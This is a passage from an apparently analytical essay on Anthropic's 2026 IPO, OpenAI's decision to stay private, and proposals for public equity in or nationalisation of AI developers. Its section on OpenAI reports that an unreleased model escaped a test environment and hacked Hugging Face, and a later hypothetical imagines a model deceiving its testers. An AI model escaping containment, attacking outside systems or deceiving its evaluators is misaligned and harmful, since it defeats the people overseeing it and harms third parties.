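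Anthropic's S-1 showed that computing for customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, which is firmer evidence than the outside estimate of its gross margin. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because gross margin also accounts for other costs, but the outside estimate was probably too low. PitchBook expected investors to judge OpenAI's offering against Anthropic's margin. If they do, OpenAI will face harder questions because Anthropic listed first.

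The scrutiny that comes with listing is mostly about money. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. Supporters of listing can reply that financial accounts are still useful to people who care about safety. For example, a regulator could use them to see when a developer's bills fall due, and so when the developer will be under most pressure to release a product.

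A stronger version of the scrutiny argument is that investors act on what they read. They buy if they trust the company's management and sell if they don't, so managers can see from the share price what investors think of them. Some investors did this in November. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the opening valuation "too rich for our tastes", according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK took the opposite view and bought $90.8 million of shares.

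Index fund managers make no such judgement. An index is a list of companies, usually weighted by the value of their shares, and an index fund tries to match the list's return by holding everything on it. When a large company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares whatever the price. The fund's manager does not need to read the prospectus, and cannot sell the shares over a bad safety record while the company remains in the index.

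MSCI, a firm that compiles indexes, planned to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November. The Nasdaq-100, an index that many American funds follow, is also due to add the company. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), another article on FinanzNachrichten, suggests that this could push the price higher still. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of the year. That is roughly 300 million shares, worth about $36 billion at the price of 3 December, or 400 times the value of ARK's purchase.

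Buying on this scale can move the price because so few shares are on sale. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold only about 6% of the company in the offering, and most of the rest belongs to people who cannot sell yet. If index funds take almost a third of that 6%, other investors must compete for what remains.

The dates fit this explanation. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day funds tracking MSCI's indexes had to buy. They had also risen in the two sessions before, perhaps because traders knew the date and bought early to sell to the funds. Technology shares had been recovering too, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from index funds. But supporters of listing should not treat the jump as investors' judgment of how well Anthropic is run.

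The usual defence of index funds is that they follow prices other investors set. If the price climbs too high, sceptics can sell, or borrow shares and bet on a fall. This works well for a company whose shares have traded for years, but less well in the first months after an offering, when borrowing shares is often expensive and most existing owners cannot sell. Investors' judgement of Anthropic should become more informative once the restrictions on selling end, probably in the first half of 2027.

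### Who gets to own a part

Index funds do support another part of the case for listing, which is broader ownership. Millions of people hold these funds through pensions and savings accounts, so they now own a little of Anthropic without having bought the shares themselves. If AI makes capital more valuable and labour less so, as many people fear, broad ownership of the leading developers would spread some of the gains.

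Individuals also bought directly. They traded about $772 million of Anthropic shares on the first day, the most for any debut since Vanda Research began keeping count in 2012, Reuters reported. That was a small part of the day's trading. By shortly after noon, investors had traded 312 million shares, according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*, and those were worth roughly $30 billion.

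Large investors also got better terms. Those who received shares in the offering paid $83 each, while an individual who bought at the opening trade paid $111.50 and was down by a third at the following week's low. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, had advised people to wait because better chances to buy often come long after a company goes public. Waiting a week would have let them buy for less, but after two weeks the shares were trading above the opening price.

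The public was also unable to buy shares until Anthropic was already very large. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, six months before the listing, and founders, staff and earlier backers had owned it while it grew to that size. Someone who wants ordinary people to share in the growth of AI could reasonably wish that Anthropic had listed years earlier. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's delay is bad for the public, even if it is good for the company.

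### Whether the price leaves room for caution

At its offering price, Anthropic was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months. Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management told Reuters that such a valuation "assumes years of rapid growth". Critics of the listing worry that a company facing such high expectations could not hold back a dangerous model. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports their view that going public will test Anthropic's commitment to safety.

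A rough calculation shows how much growth the price requires. An investor who buys at $83 and wants a return of 10% a year for five years needs the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion at the end. If investors then value it at eight times its yearly sales, which would still be generous for a mature company, sales have to reach about $300 billion. That is 4.4 times the rate of the third quarter of 2026, or growth of about 35% a year. The required growth would be higher if Anthropic issued more shares in the meantime.

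Suppose that Anthropic delays its whole business by three months to test its models for longer. It then reaches every future level of sales a quarter late, so sales at the end of the five years are about 7% lower, and the shares are worth about 7% less. For an investor who paid $121, and so needs growth of about 45% a year, the loss is about 9%. Either loss amounts to more than $100 billion. But the shares rose by at least 10% in each of two consecutive sessions at the end of November, so a loss of this size would hardly stand out.

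Supporters of listing also argue that the cash it raises eases pressure from investors. A private developer that plans to raise money again in six months has to keep its next investors happy, whereas Anthropic already has enough money to operate for several years without growing. Investors also knew when they bought shares that the founders and trustees would keep control, and that the directors could not pursue only profit. At the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

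This reply is convincing if the delay is short and either rivals match it or customers barely notice it. If a competitor releases a better model during the three months, some customers will switch and may not return, and the loss could be many times 7%. Private developers face the same danger, but a high share price means there is more to lose, especially for employees who hold much of their wealth in shares.

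Anthropic seems to accept that competition limits how cautious it can be. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the company is prepared to let outside evaluators work inside it, but will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does the same. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. If he is right, investors have paid $83 or more a share, without adequate warning, for a company that may one day deliberately sacrifice returns for safety.

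## The case for staying private for now

A developer that expects to give up returns for safety can avoid disappointing public shareholders by staying private for now. This is roughly OpenAI's position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says it is a bad time to list because the company may have to stop training runs or hold back models. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI also has heavy losses and has struggled to get the price it wants from private investors. Those problems could well have delayed a listing even without safety concerns.

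### What OpenAI has said

Altman made an early version of the argument in June 2023, when OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) quotes his prediction that a company developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make decisions "public market investors would view very strangely". He did not want those investors to sue him. By December 2025 his opposition had softened. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "0%" excited about running a public company but in some ways looked forward to OpenAI being one, though he expected it to be "really annoying" too.

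OpenAI announced its confidential draft S-1 on 8 June 2026, mainly because it expected the news to leak. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) gives one reason for waiting, that some of the company's plans are "likely easier as a private company". It doesn't name those plans, and it keeps open the option of listing sooner.

The plans became easier to guess over the summer. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then froze some experiments and paused a major training run, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). On 3 September Altman told Axios that progress on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would probably determine how fast the company moved from then on, as quoted in The Next Web's *Altman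 sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*.

The following week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Amid the resulting alarm, Altman told *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called his statement the first on-the-record confirmation that the company would not list in 2026. According to *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

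### How a share price could get in the way

Suppose a listed developer has told investors that a new model will add $3 billion to its revenue in the last quarter of the year. In September its researchers find that the model deceives its testers, and they ask for three more months. A delay would make the company miss its forecast, and the shares would probably fall when investors heard about it. Staff who hold shares would lose money, which would make it easier for rivals to hire them. People who bought shares the week before might sue, arguing that the company already knew about the problem. The managers can still delay the model, but they have several reasons to hope that the researchers are wrong.

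A private developer can explain the same delay in confidence to a few dozen large investors, who usually can't sell their shares quickly. Its valuation changes mainly when it raises money, and by then it may have released the model.

Dealing with governments and rivals is also easier in private. Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI still had to work out "how the industry and governments can work together", and he declined to announce private discussions between AI companies in advance. A company selling shares has less freedom to keep such discussions private. If it were close to agreeing to train its next model more slowly, investors would want to know, and it could be liable for leaving this out of the prospectus.

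OpenAI's structure offers some protection from the lawsuits Altman feared in 2023. The company is now a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, as The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026) explains. Its directors could therefore defend putting safety ahead of profit. That defence would not apply if shareholders complained that the company had misled them about its plans.

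This argument supports never listing more than it supports listing in 2027. Altman expects the next generation of models to be "sobering for everybody". If he is right, OpenAI is more likely to need to stop a training run next year than this year, and by then it may have public shareholders. The best reply is that the rules may be clearer by then. Altman wants AI companies to agree on common standards for development and testing. If they did, a delay would often affect rivals too, and investors could allow for delays when deciding what to pay for shares.

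But OpenAI has not said what would have to be settled before it goes public. Altman says the business must be ready, and the company must be ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology". Outsiders have no way to tell when OpenAI has met these conditions.

### Money as the other reason

OpenAI was considering a 2027 listing long before the alarm of September 2026. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was aiming to list in 2027. In late June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering 2027 again, after many investors had come to expect an earlier date. Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

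In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) does not mention any condition about safety. Friar called the listing "another fundraise" and said the company could choose when to list because it had raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March (up from $110 billion in February). OpenAI's investors also wanted a clearer view of its finances, which would have compared poorly with Anthropic's if both companies had listed that autumn.

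The reported $1 trillion target does not fully explain why OpenAI put off its listing. By mid-September private investors were offering to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*), so on paper OpenAI had already passed the figure Altman was said to be waiting for. Perhaps it was now hoping for more, since by then it thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. It may also have doubted that the public would pay as much as a few keen private investors would.

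The financial explanation accounts for both the dates and the contrast with Anthropic. Anthropic faced the same public alarm, and it was the company Coxon had resigned from, but its finances were much stronger and it sold shares about ten weeks later.

The safety explanation accounts for other facts. Altman was worried about public investors in 2023, when OpenAI was far smaller and had $10 billion from Microsoft. In 2026 the company paused a training run in the summer and shelved a model in September. It lost time and probably revenue as a result, and would not have needed to take either step if safety were only an excuse.

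Both explanations can be true, and each strengthens the other. A three-month delay hurts a company more when it is losing over $10 billion a quarter, so OpenAI's weak finances are a reason to take its safety argument seriously. And if OpenAI may have to pause at any time, its revenue is harder to predict, which lowers the price investors will pay. Still, Altman has an obvious motive to talk about safety, because admitting that OpenAI couldn't get the price it wanted would push the price down further. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes Altman's fears seriously but wonders whether Altman finds them easier to discuss than present concerns.

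### How hard private investors press

In September Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. The absence of pressure depends on private investors continuing to fund the company, and over the next three months many were reluctant to do so.

| Date (2026) | Amount sought | Valuation before the new money | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | at least $30bn | about $1.4tn | Early talks |
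| 22 October | up to $30bn | $1.25tn | OpenAI had cut the price after investors objected |
| 2 November | $30bn | $1.25tn | Less than half raised |
| 6 November | up to $20bn | $1.25tn | First $11bn received |
| 1 December | up to $20bn | $1.25tn | Incomplete, with more time for investors to join |

The Straits Times (2026) reported the September target in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*, and the early November shortfall comes from *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). According to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company lowered both its targets because interest was lower than it had expected. One financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of their wealthy clients wanted to take part, and described "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (Faisal,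 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

Even the full $20 billion would cover a little under six months of OpenAI's losses at their recent rate. Its adjusted operating losses, which leave out stock pay that uses no cash, came to $21.0 billion for April to September. OpenAI also has whatever remains of the $122 billion from March. If its investors have paid that in full, the company can probably reach the middle of 2027 without listing. But it started looking for $30 billion more only six months after closing that round, and with its compute commitments it will have to go back to investors many times.

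Investors can ask for something each time a company raises money. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue were leading OpenAI's new round in October, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI was negotiating at the same time for more computing capacity from the UAE. Nobody has reported that one deal depends on the other. Even so, a backer that can supply both money and computing capacity has a lot of bargaining power, and it can write its conditions into a contract, as Google did with Anthropic.

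Investors also want to be able to sell their shares. They have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, Garfinkle notes, and most of them can get a large return only if it lists or somebody else buys their shares. OpenAI presented its latest funding round as a "bridge" to a listing, so the new investors will expect one fairly soon. Some of its backers are listed companies with impatient shareholders of their own. When Bloomberg reported in June that the listing might be delayed, shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13%.

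Private investors helped to reverse a decision by OpenAI's board in November 2023, when the company had no public shareholders. After the board dismissed Altman, investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and almost all the staff threatened to leave. He returned within a week.

Private investors seem to have tolerated OpenAI's pauses. News that it had shelved a model came out in the same week as news that it was seeking $30 billion, and investors' known objections were about the price and how much cash the company uses. This is only one case, and investors who disliked the delays may have stayed away without saying why. But it fits the most plausible version of OpenAI's claim, that private investors press a company less often than stock market investors do. Private investors aren't necessarily gentler when the company needs their money.

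### What outsiders cannot see

While OpenAI's S-1 is confidential, outsiders have to rely on leaks, which often conflict. CNBC put the amount raised in the new round at $15 billion by 12 November, according to a post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Nearly three weeks later, the *Financial Times* put it at about $11 billion. The higher figure may include promises as well as cash. Bloomberg's sources for the first $11 billion did not name the investors (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), so the public does not know for certain who now owns a larger part of the company.

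A larger uncertainty is how long OpenAI can wait. Oracle's shareholders, for example, have a strong interest in whether OpenAI can pay for the computing capacity it has ordered, but they cannot look up its cash balance. Outsiders also cannot work out how much a six-month pause would cost OpenAI, though that figure would be the best test of Altman's promise to stand up to investors.

A private AI developer can keep its finances confidential and still publish information about safety. The public learned of the Hugging Face incident and the paused training run while OpenAI was private, and Altman argues in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that AI companies should be more open about serious accidents. A developer could also publish audited accounts without selling any shares, but OpenAI has chosen not to do so before it lists. Under SEC rules,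 it will normally have to make its S-1 public at least 15 days before the roadshow begins.

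## The case for giving the public a share

A stock market listing lets people with savings buy part of an AI developer. Some American politicians and executives want to give every resident a part, through a public fund that would hold shares for them. They hope to spread the wealth from AI, and some also want the public to have a say in how companies develop it. At today's valuations the payments to residents would be small, so the case depends mostly on how much AI companies grow and whether the fund gets voting rights.

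### Three proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies of 50% of their equity, payable in new shares. *An End to AI Competition*, from the think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would create another 100 and hand them to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

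The tax would apply to any company that makes more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split them off. Google could then no longer fund DeepMind from its advertising profits, so DeepMind would need outside investors, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

A seven-member commission would run the fund. The president would appoint its members from lists that congressional leaders supply, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The new shares would match every existing class, so at Anthropic the fund would get half of the founders' special votes and half of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's. With half the votes, the fund could block a decision but not pass one alone. The commission would also choose directors for each company's board. These directors could put public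 safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

OpenAI's version is voluntary and much smaller. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". The fund would hold a diversified mix of investments, and OpenAI could donate shares to start it, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a CNBC report. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* describes a more specific plan that the *Financial Times* reported in July. Each leading American developer would give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at the time.

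President Trump has been vaguer. In June he said he would look into government stakes in the leading developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He described an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thought people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware.

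| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposal | Trump's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's stake | 50% | 5% | No figure |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Talks have been about voluntary gifts |
| Votes and board seats | Both | Not specified | Not specified |
| Yearly payout | 5% of the fund's value, for cash payments and public services | Dividends to citizens | Possibly dividends |

None of the three was close to happening in early December 2026. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since it was referred to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may help, but Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto it.

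OpenAI and the White House have announced no deal. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), a source described OpenAI's proposal as very preliminary, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. The government took its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, but stakes in AI developers would probably need a new law. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in 2025, but they had not led to a fund by June 2026, according to The Center Square.

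### What each resident would get

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offering price, and 340 million residents share the public's stake equally. The fund holding that stake sells 4% of its shares each year and pays out the proceeds.

| | 50% stake | 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake | $750bn | $75bn |
| Stock per resident | about $2,200 | about $220 |
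| First year's payment per resident | about $88 | about $9 |

If the share price didn't change, the payment would shrink by 4% a year because the fund would have fewer shares left to sell. After ten years, the fund's stake would have fallen from 50% of the company to about a third.

Sanders hopes for much more. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% yearly payout could give everyone more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right if the whole payout goes to cash payments and none to health care or housing. But half of the AI industry is worth $7 trillion only if the whole industry is worth $14 trillion. Anthropic at its offering price and OpenAI at its latest valuation are together worth about $2.75 trillion, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other large technology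 firms. The fund's value could fall quickly, as Nvidia's share price did in the autumn of 2026.

The fund would also struggle to turn its shares into cash. Under the bill, the yearly payout cannot force the fund to sell any shares, which suggests that Sanders expects the money to come largely from dividends. Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends. If it did, private shareholders would receive as much as the public, so paying the public $37.5 billion (5% of $750 billion) would cost the company $75 billion, more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

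The commission could sell shares instead, but 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, about twice what SpaceX and Anthropic raised in their record listings. Selling that much every year would probably push prices down.

Alaska and Norway, Sanders's models, did not have this problem because their funds began with cash from oil. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes a sovereign wealth fund as a government fund that invests surplus state revenue. Sanders's fund would instead start with shares in a single industry, many of them in companies that use all their cash to grow.

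The bill would also make it more expensive for developers to raise money. Whenever a company issued shares after the first tax, including shares given to staff as pay, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose OpenAI sold $20 billion of new shares. The fund would own half of the company, including half of the new cash, without paying anything, so the private shareholders would in effect give it $10 billion. Because the "one-time" tax would return every time a developer needed outside investors, developers would have a good reason to borrow instead. The debt would put them in more danger if their growth slowed.

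### Training data, jobs and votes

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI models learned from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore own part of the result. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) treats this material as an input that AI companies did not produce and have not paid for. Since nobody can measure how much each person's writing added to a model, equal payments are a reasonable approximation.

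According to LPE Project, a left-leaning law and economics site, the models would be worthless without the public's data. This is a fair argument for paying the public something, but it does not show how much. The models would also be worthless without chips, electricity and researchers, and whoever provides each of these could claim half the company by the same reasoning. Much of the data also came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing. The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because Alaska owned the oil under its land and could sell each barrel only once, while a book is still available after a model has been trained on it.

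A second argument is that AI may move income from workers to the owners of capital. OpenAI's fund is partly a response to this. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots". Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, expect that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. A public stake would then work a little like insurance, because AI companies would probably become more valuable as they took over more work, and the fund could pay more to people who had lost wages.

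The fund would provide little insurance at first. To pay every resident $10,000 a year at a 5% payout, it would need $68 trillion, about ten times Sanders's estimate. AI companies would have to grow enormously before the fund could replace many people's wages. But if they did, people would probably need the money most, and by then the shares would cost the government far more.

Shares would also give a fund part of the developers' value sooner than a tax on profits would. Developers that lose money owe little or no profit tax, even though they may be worth more than a trillion dollars because investors expect profits later. By the time those profits arrived, the companies might have persuaded Congress to lower the tax.

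The third argument is that an owner has a say in a company's decisions, while a tax collector learns about them from its accounts, often a year later. A director can ask for a model's test results before its release and object while the company can still change its plan. Shareholders rarely vote on releases, so board seats matter more than votes. OpenAI's 5% would give the public very little say, even if the shares carried ordinary votes.

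Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A single owner with half the votes in every leading developer could be unusually good at this, because developers are reluctant to slow down unless their rivals do too. However, the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. If the commission made OpenAI and Anthropic delay their next models at the same time, the companies could argue that it had broken this rule. Sanders could solve the problem by adding an exception for safety. Without one, the commission might have to ask each company to pause alone, which is what each would resist most.

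### How far the support goes

David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, opposed Sanders's plan but understood its appeal. He blamed the heads of AI companies for talking so much about danger and lost jobs, and so little about the good AI could do, that even conservatives liked the idea. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he wrote in a post that Ma quotes. But he thought government ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and state power that had already begun. In his view, officials who controlled AI could use it to watch citizens and make their benefits depend on approved behaviour.

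Sacks's objection is much stronger against a 50% stake with board seats than against a 5% stake with no votes. He attributes the plan's appeal to executives telling people that AI would take their jobs. If he is right, developers will find it hard to warn about unemployment and still argue that private owners should keep all the gains.

The findings at the start of Sanders's bill list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates their agreement. The bill quotes Musk's call for government cheques, which does not mention public ownership. Sanders also relies on an earlier Anthropic page of collected policy ideas, where the company wrote that "we don't know what the optimal policies will prove to be".

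Anthropic set out its position in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and a longer policy framework. For an economy with about 5% unemployment, Anthropic (2026) suggests that the federal government, which already opens investment accounts for newborns, also open them for young adults and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually for everyone of working age. The accounts can now hold only index funds, but Anthropic would also allow equity in AI companies to fund them.

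Anthropic considers sovereign wealth funds only for a future with unprecedented unemployment. Even for that future, it says it is researching them and is not ready to advocate them, according to Gizmodo. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a basic income in such a future (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's preference for accounts suits a company that wants to share wealth but keep control, because each person would own the investments in their account and no government commission would get a seat on Anthropic's board.

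### When the regulator owns shares

A government that profits from a company may regulate it too gently. In July 2026 the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios noted that a stake in OpenAI would have given the government a financial interest in that decision.

The size of the stake matters a great deal. If a three-month safety delay reduced the value of a $1.5 trillion developer by 7%, the public would lose about $5 billion on a 5% stake, or $15 per resident, and about $52 billion on a 50% stake, or $154 per resident. The government already has an interest in every profitable company's success because it takes 21% of taxable profit, and a 5% stake would not add much to that interest.

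Officials could still judge their own success by the share price. Trump could point to Intel, whose shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took its stake, partly because chip shares in general had soared. Similar pride in an AI developer could make a president slow to restrict its models. A stake in only one developer would also give officials a reason to favour it over its rivals, which is a good argument for OpenAI's suggestion that all developers should contribute.

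Sanders's bill includes some protection against this conflict. The commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. They would publish their votes, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or failure to do the job, if the courts accept that limit. Their goals include public safety, and their only financial goal is solvency. But the yearly payout depends on market value, so a commission that slowed down AI companies could cut every voter's payment. The bill averages prices over one year, and a payout averaged over several years would weaken this pressure.

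Companies may also offer shares to protect themselves. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The timing gives this suspicion some support. Tom's Hardware pointed out that OpenAI's 5% proposal became public days after Washington delayed its GPT-5.6 model. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

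In OpenAI's defence, Sam Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, over a year before that delay. He also wanted OpenAI's rivals to give the same share. The arrangement could still protect all of them from strict rules, or from new competitors outside the fund. The best answer is to leave the companies nothing to bargain with, which Congress could do by fixing the same percentage for everyone by law and giving the shares to a body with no role in regulation.

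Sanders's levy is compulsory, so a company could not offer it in exchange for anything. Whether such a forced transfer is constitutional is a separate question. American Action Forum expects that companies would later use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. A government with $750 billion of shares in a developer would also have a strong reason to rescue it. The bill forbids using the fund's money for a rescue, but Congress could use other money.

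### Taxes and publicly built AI

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's worry about a few people holding so much wealth and power. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they prefer an energy tax and AI that the public sector builds itself, though they do not reject a public fund outright.

An energy tax would raise cash immediately, even from developers that make no profit. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would bring in about $88 million. To match the $30 billion a year from selling 4% of a $750 billion stake, the government would need to tax about 340 such data centres, or 34 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The tax would also give developers a reason to use less electricity. But a developer that became much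 more profitable or valuable without using more electricity would pay no more tax.

Publicly built AI would give people a model that does not depend on a private company's decisions. Swiss public institutions released one, Apertus, in 2025. A public model would give the public more control than a 5% stake, but only over that model, and no share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's profits. Competing with those companies' models would also take a lot of public money.

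Some members of the House of Representatives have proposed taxing large AI companies on their revenue or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that the rate would rise automatically with unemployment, and that the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. This would be more direct insurance against job losses than a public fund, because the tax would bring in more when people lost their jobs, while a fund's payments would follow share prices, which can fall in the same recession.

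## The case for public ownership

Some people want the government to own the leading AI developers outright, not just tax them or take shares in them. One plan aims to keep OpenAI's and Anthropic's products available if investors give up on the companies, while another aims to take a dangerous technology away from private owners. A well-known forecast from 2024 was that the state would take charge for the sake of national security. The United States had done none of this by early December 2026. Switzerland has built a public model at low cost, but the model is well behind the best private ones, so it is weak evidence that a state could run a frontier developer.

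### If investors give up

In June 2026 Sanders and Schneier preferred building a public model over seizing private companies, partly because a government that held shares might weaken its own rules. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed turning both companies into government agencies if they fail in the financial markets. The two positions are compatible, because a company that investors have abandoned has no share price for officials to protect.

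Schneier and Sanders doubt that frontier models can earn back their cost. A model is expensive to train and goes out of date within months. Open and Chinese models are only a few months behind and do similar work for free. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model and, after running costs, earns $6 billion from it before a free rival catches up. Its investors lose $4 billion, even if the model is worth $30 billion to its users. Investors would stop funding such models, but public funding could still make sense.

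Free rival models also weaken the case for public money. If anyone can get a similar model for free a few months later, the government would be spending billions to get it slightly sooner. Schneier and Sanders would have to show that those months matter, or that the free models would improve more slowly without OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of them.

Their design splits the companies' work in two:

| | Research and products | Computing |
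|---|---|---|
| Model | National laboratory | Electricity or water utility |
| Owner | Federal government | Local or regional public utilities |
| Funding | Congress's research budget | Customers' fees, plus capital for new infrastructure |
| Price | Not specified | Regulated fees |
| Oversight | Congress | Regulators, who weigh low fees against investment |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity, so a government that took them over would get their contracts but few data centres. The new utilities would have to buy or build their own, or keep renting.

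Pricing is a harder problem. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers, and much of the rest on developing new models. A utility that charged only what it cost to serve customers could cut prices steeply, but Congress would have to pay for the research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, and Anthropic was spending at a similar yearly rate on research computing alone in early 2026. The two sums add up to nearly $40 billion a year, equal to about a fifth of the $200 billion research portfolio that Congress already manages. If the utility charged more and passed the surplus to the laboratory, taxpayers would pay less, but officials would have the same reason as a private company to keep prices high.

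Schneier and Sanders expect a public system to cost less, because laboratories that cooperate would not need to duplicate each other's training runs. Two laboratories that shared everything might save up to half of their training costs. But Google and xAI would still compete with them, and a public laboratory that trained less would probably fall behind.

The public laboratories would also have different goals. They would take no advertising money, train only on properly licensed data, and aim for useful products instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. These goals partly answer Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labour and would remain one under a new owner. A laboratory told to help nurses keep records would build different products from one told to replace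 nurses. But a hospital could still use the time saved to employ fewer nurses.

Anthropic's shares were trading well above their offering price in early December, so markets had not rejected the company. OpenAI is closer to the failure that Schneier and Sanders describe, because it is losing a lot of money and has had trouble raising more, but investors still valued it at over $1 trillion. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a simpler argument that would apply if either company needed rescuing, which is that taxpayers who pay for a bailout should own the company they rescue.

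### If AI is a weapon

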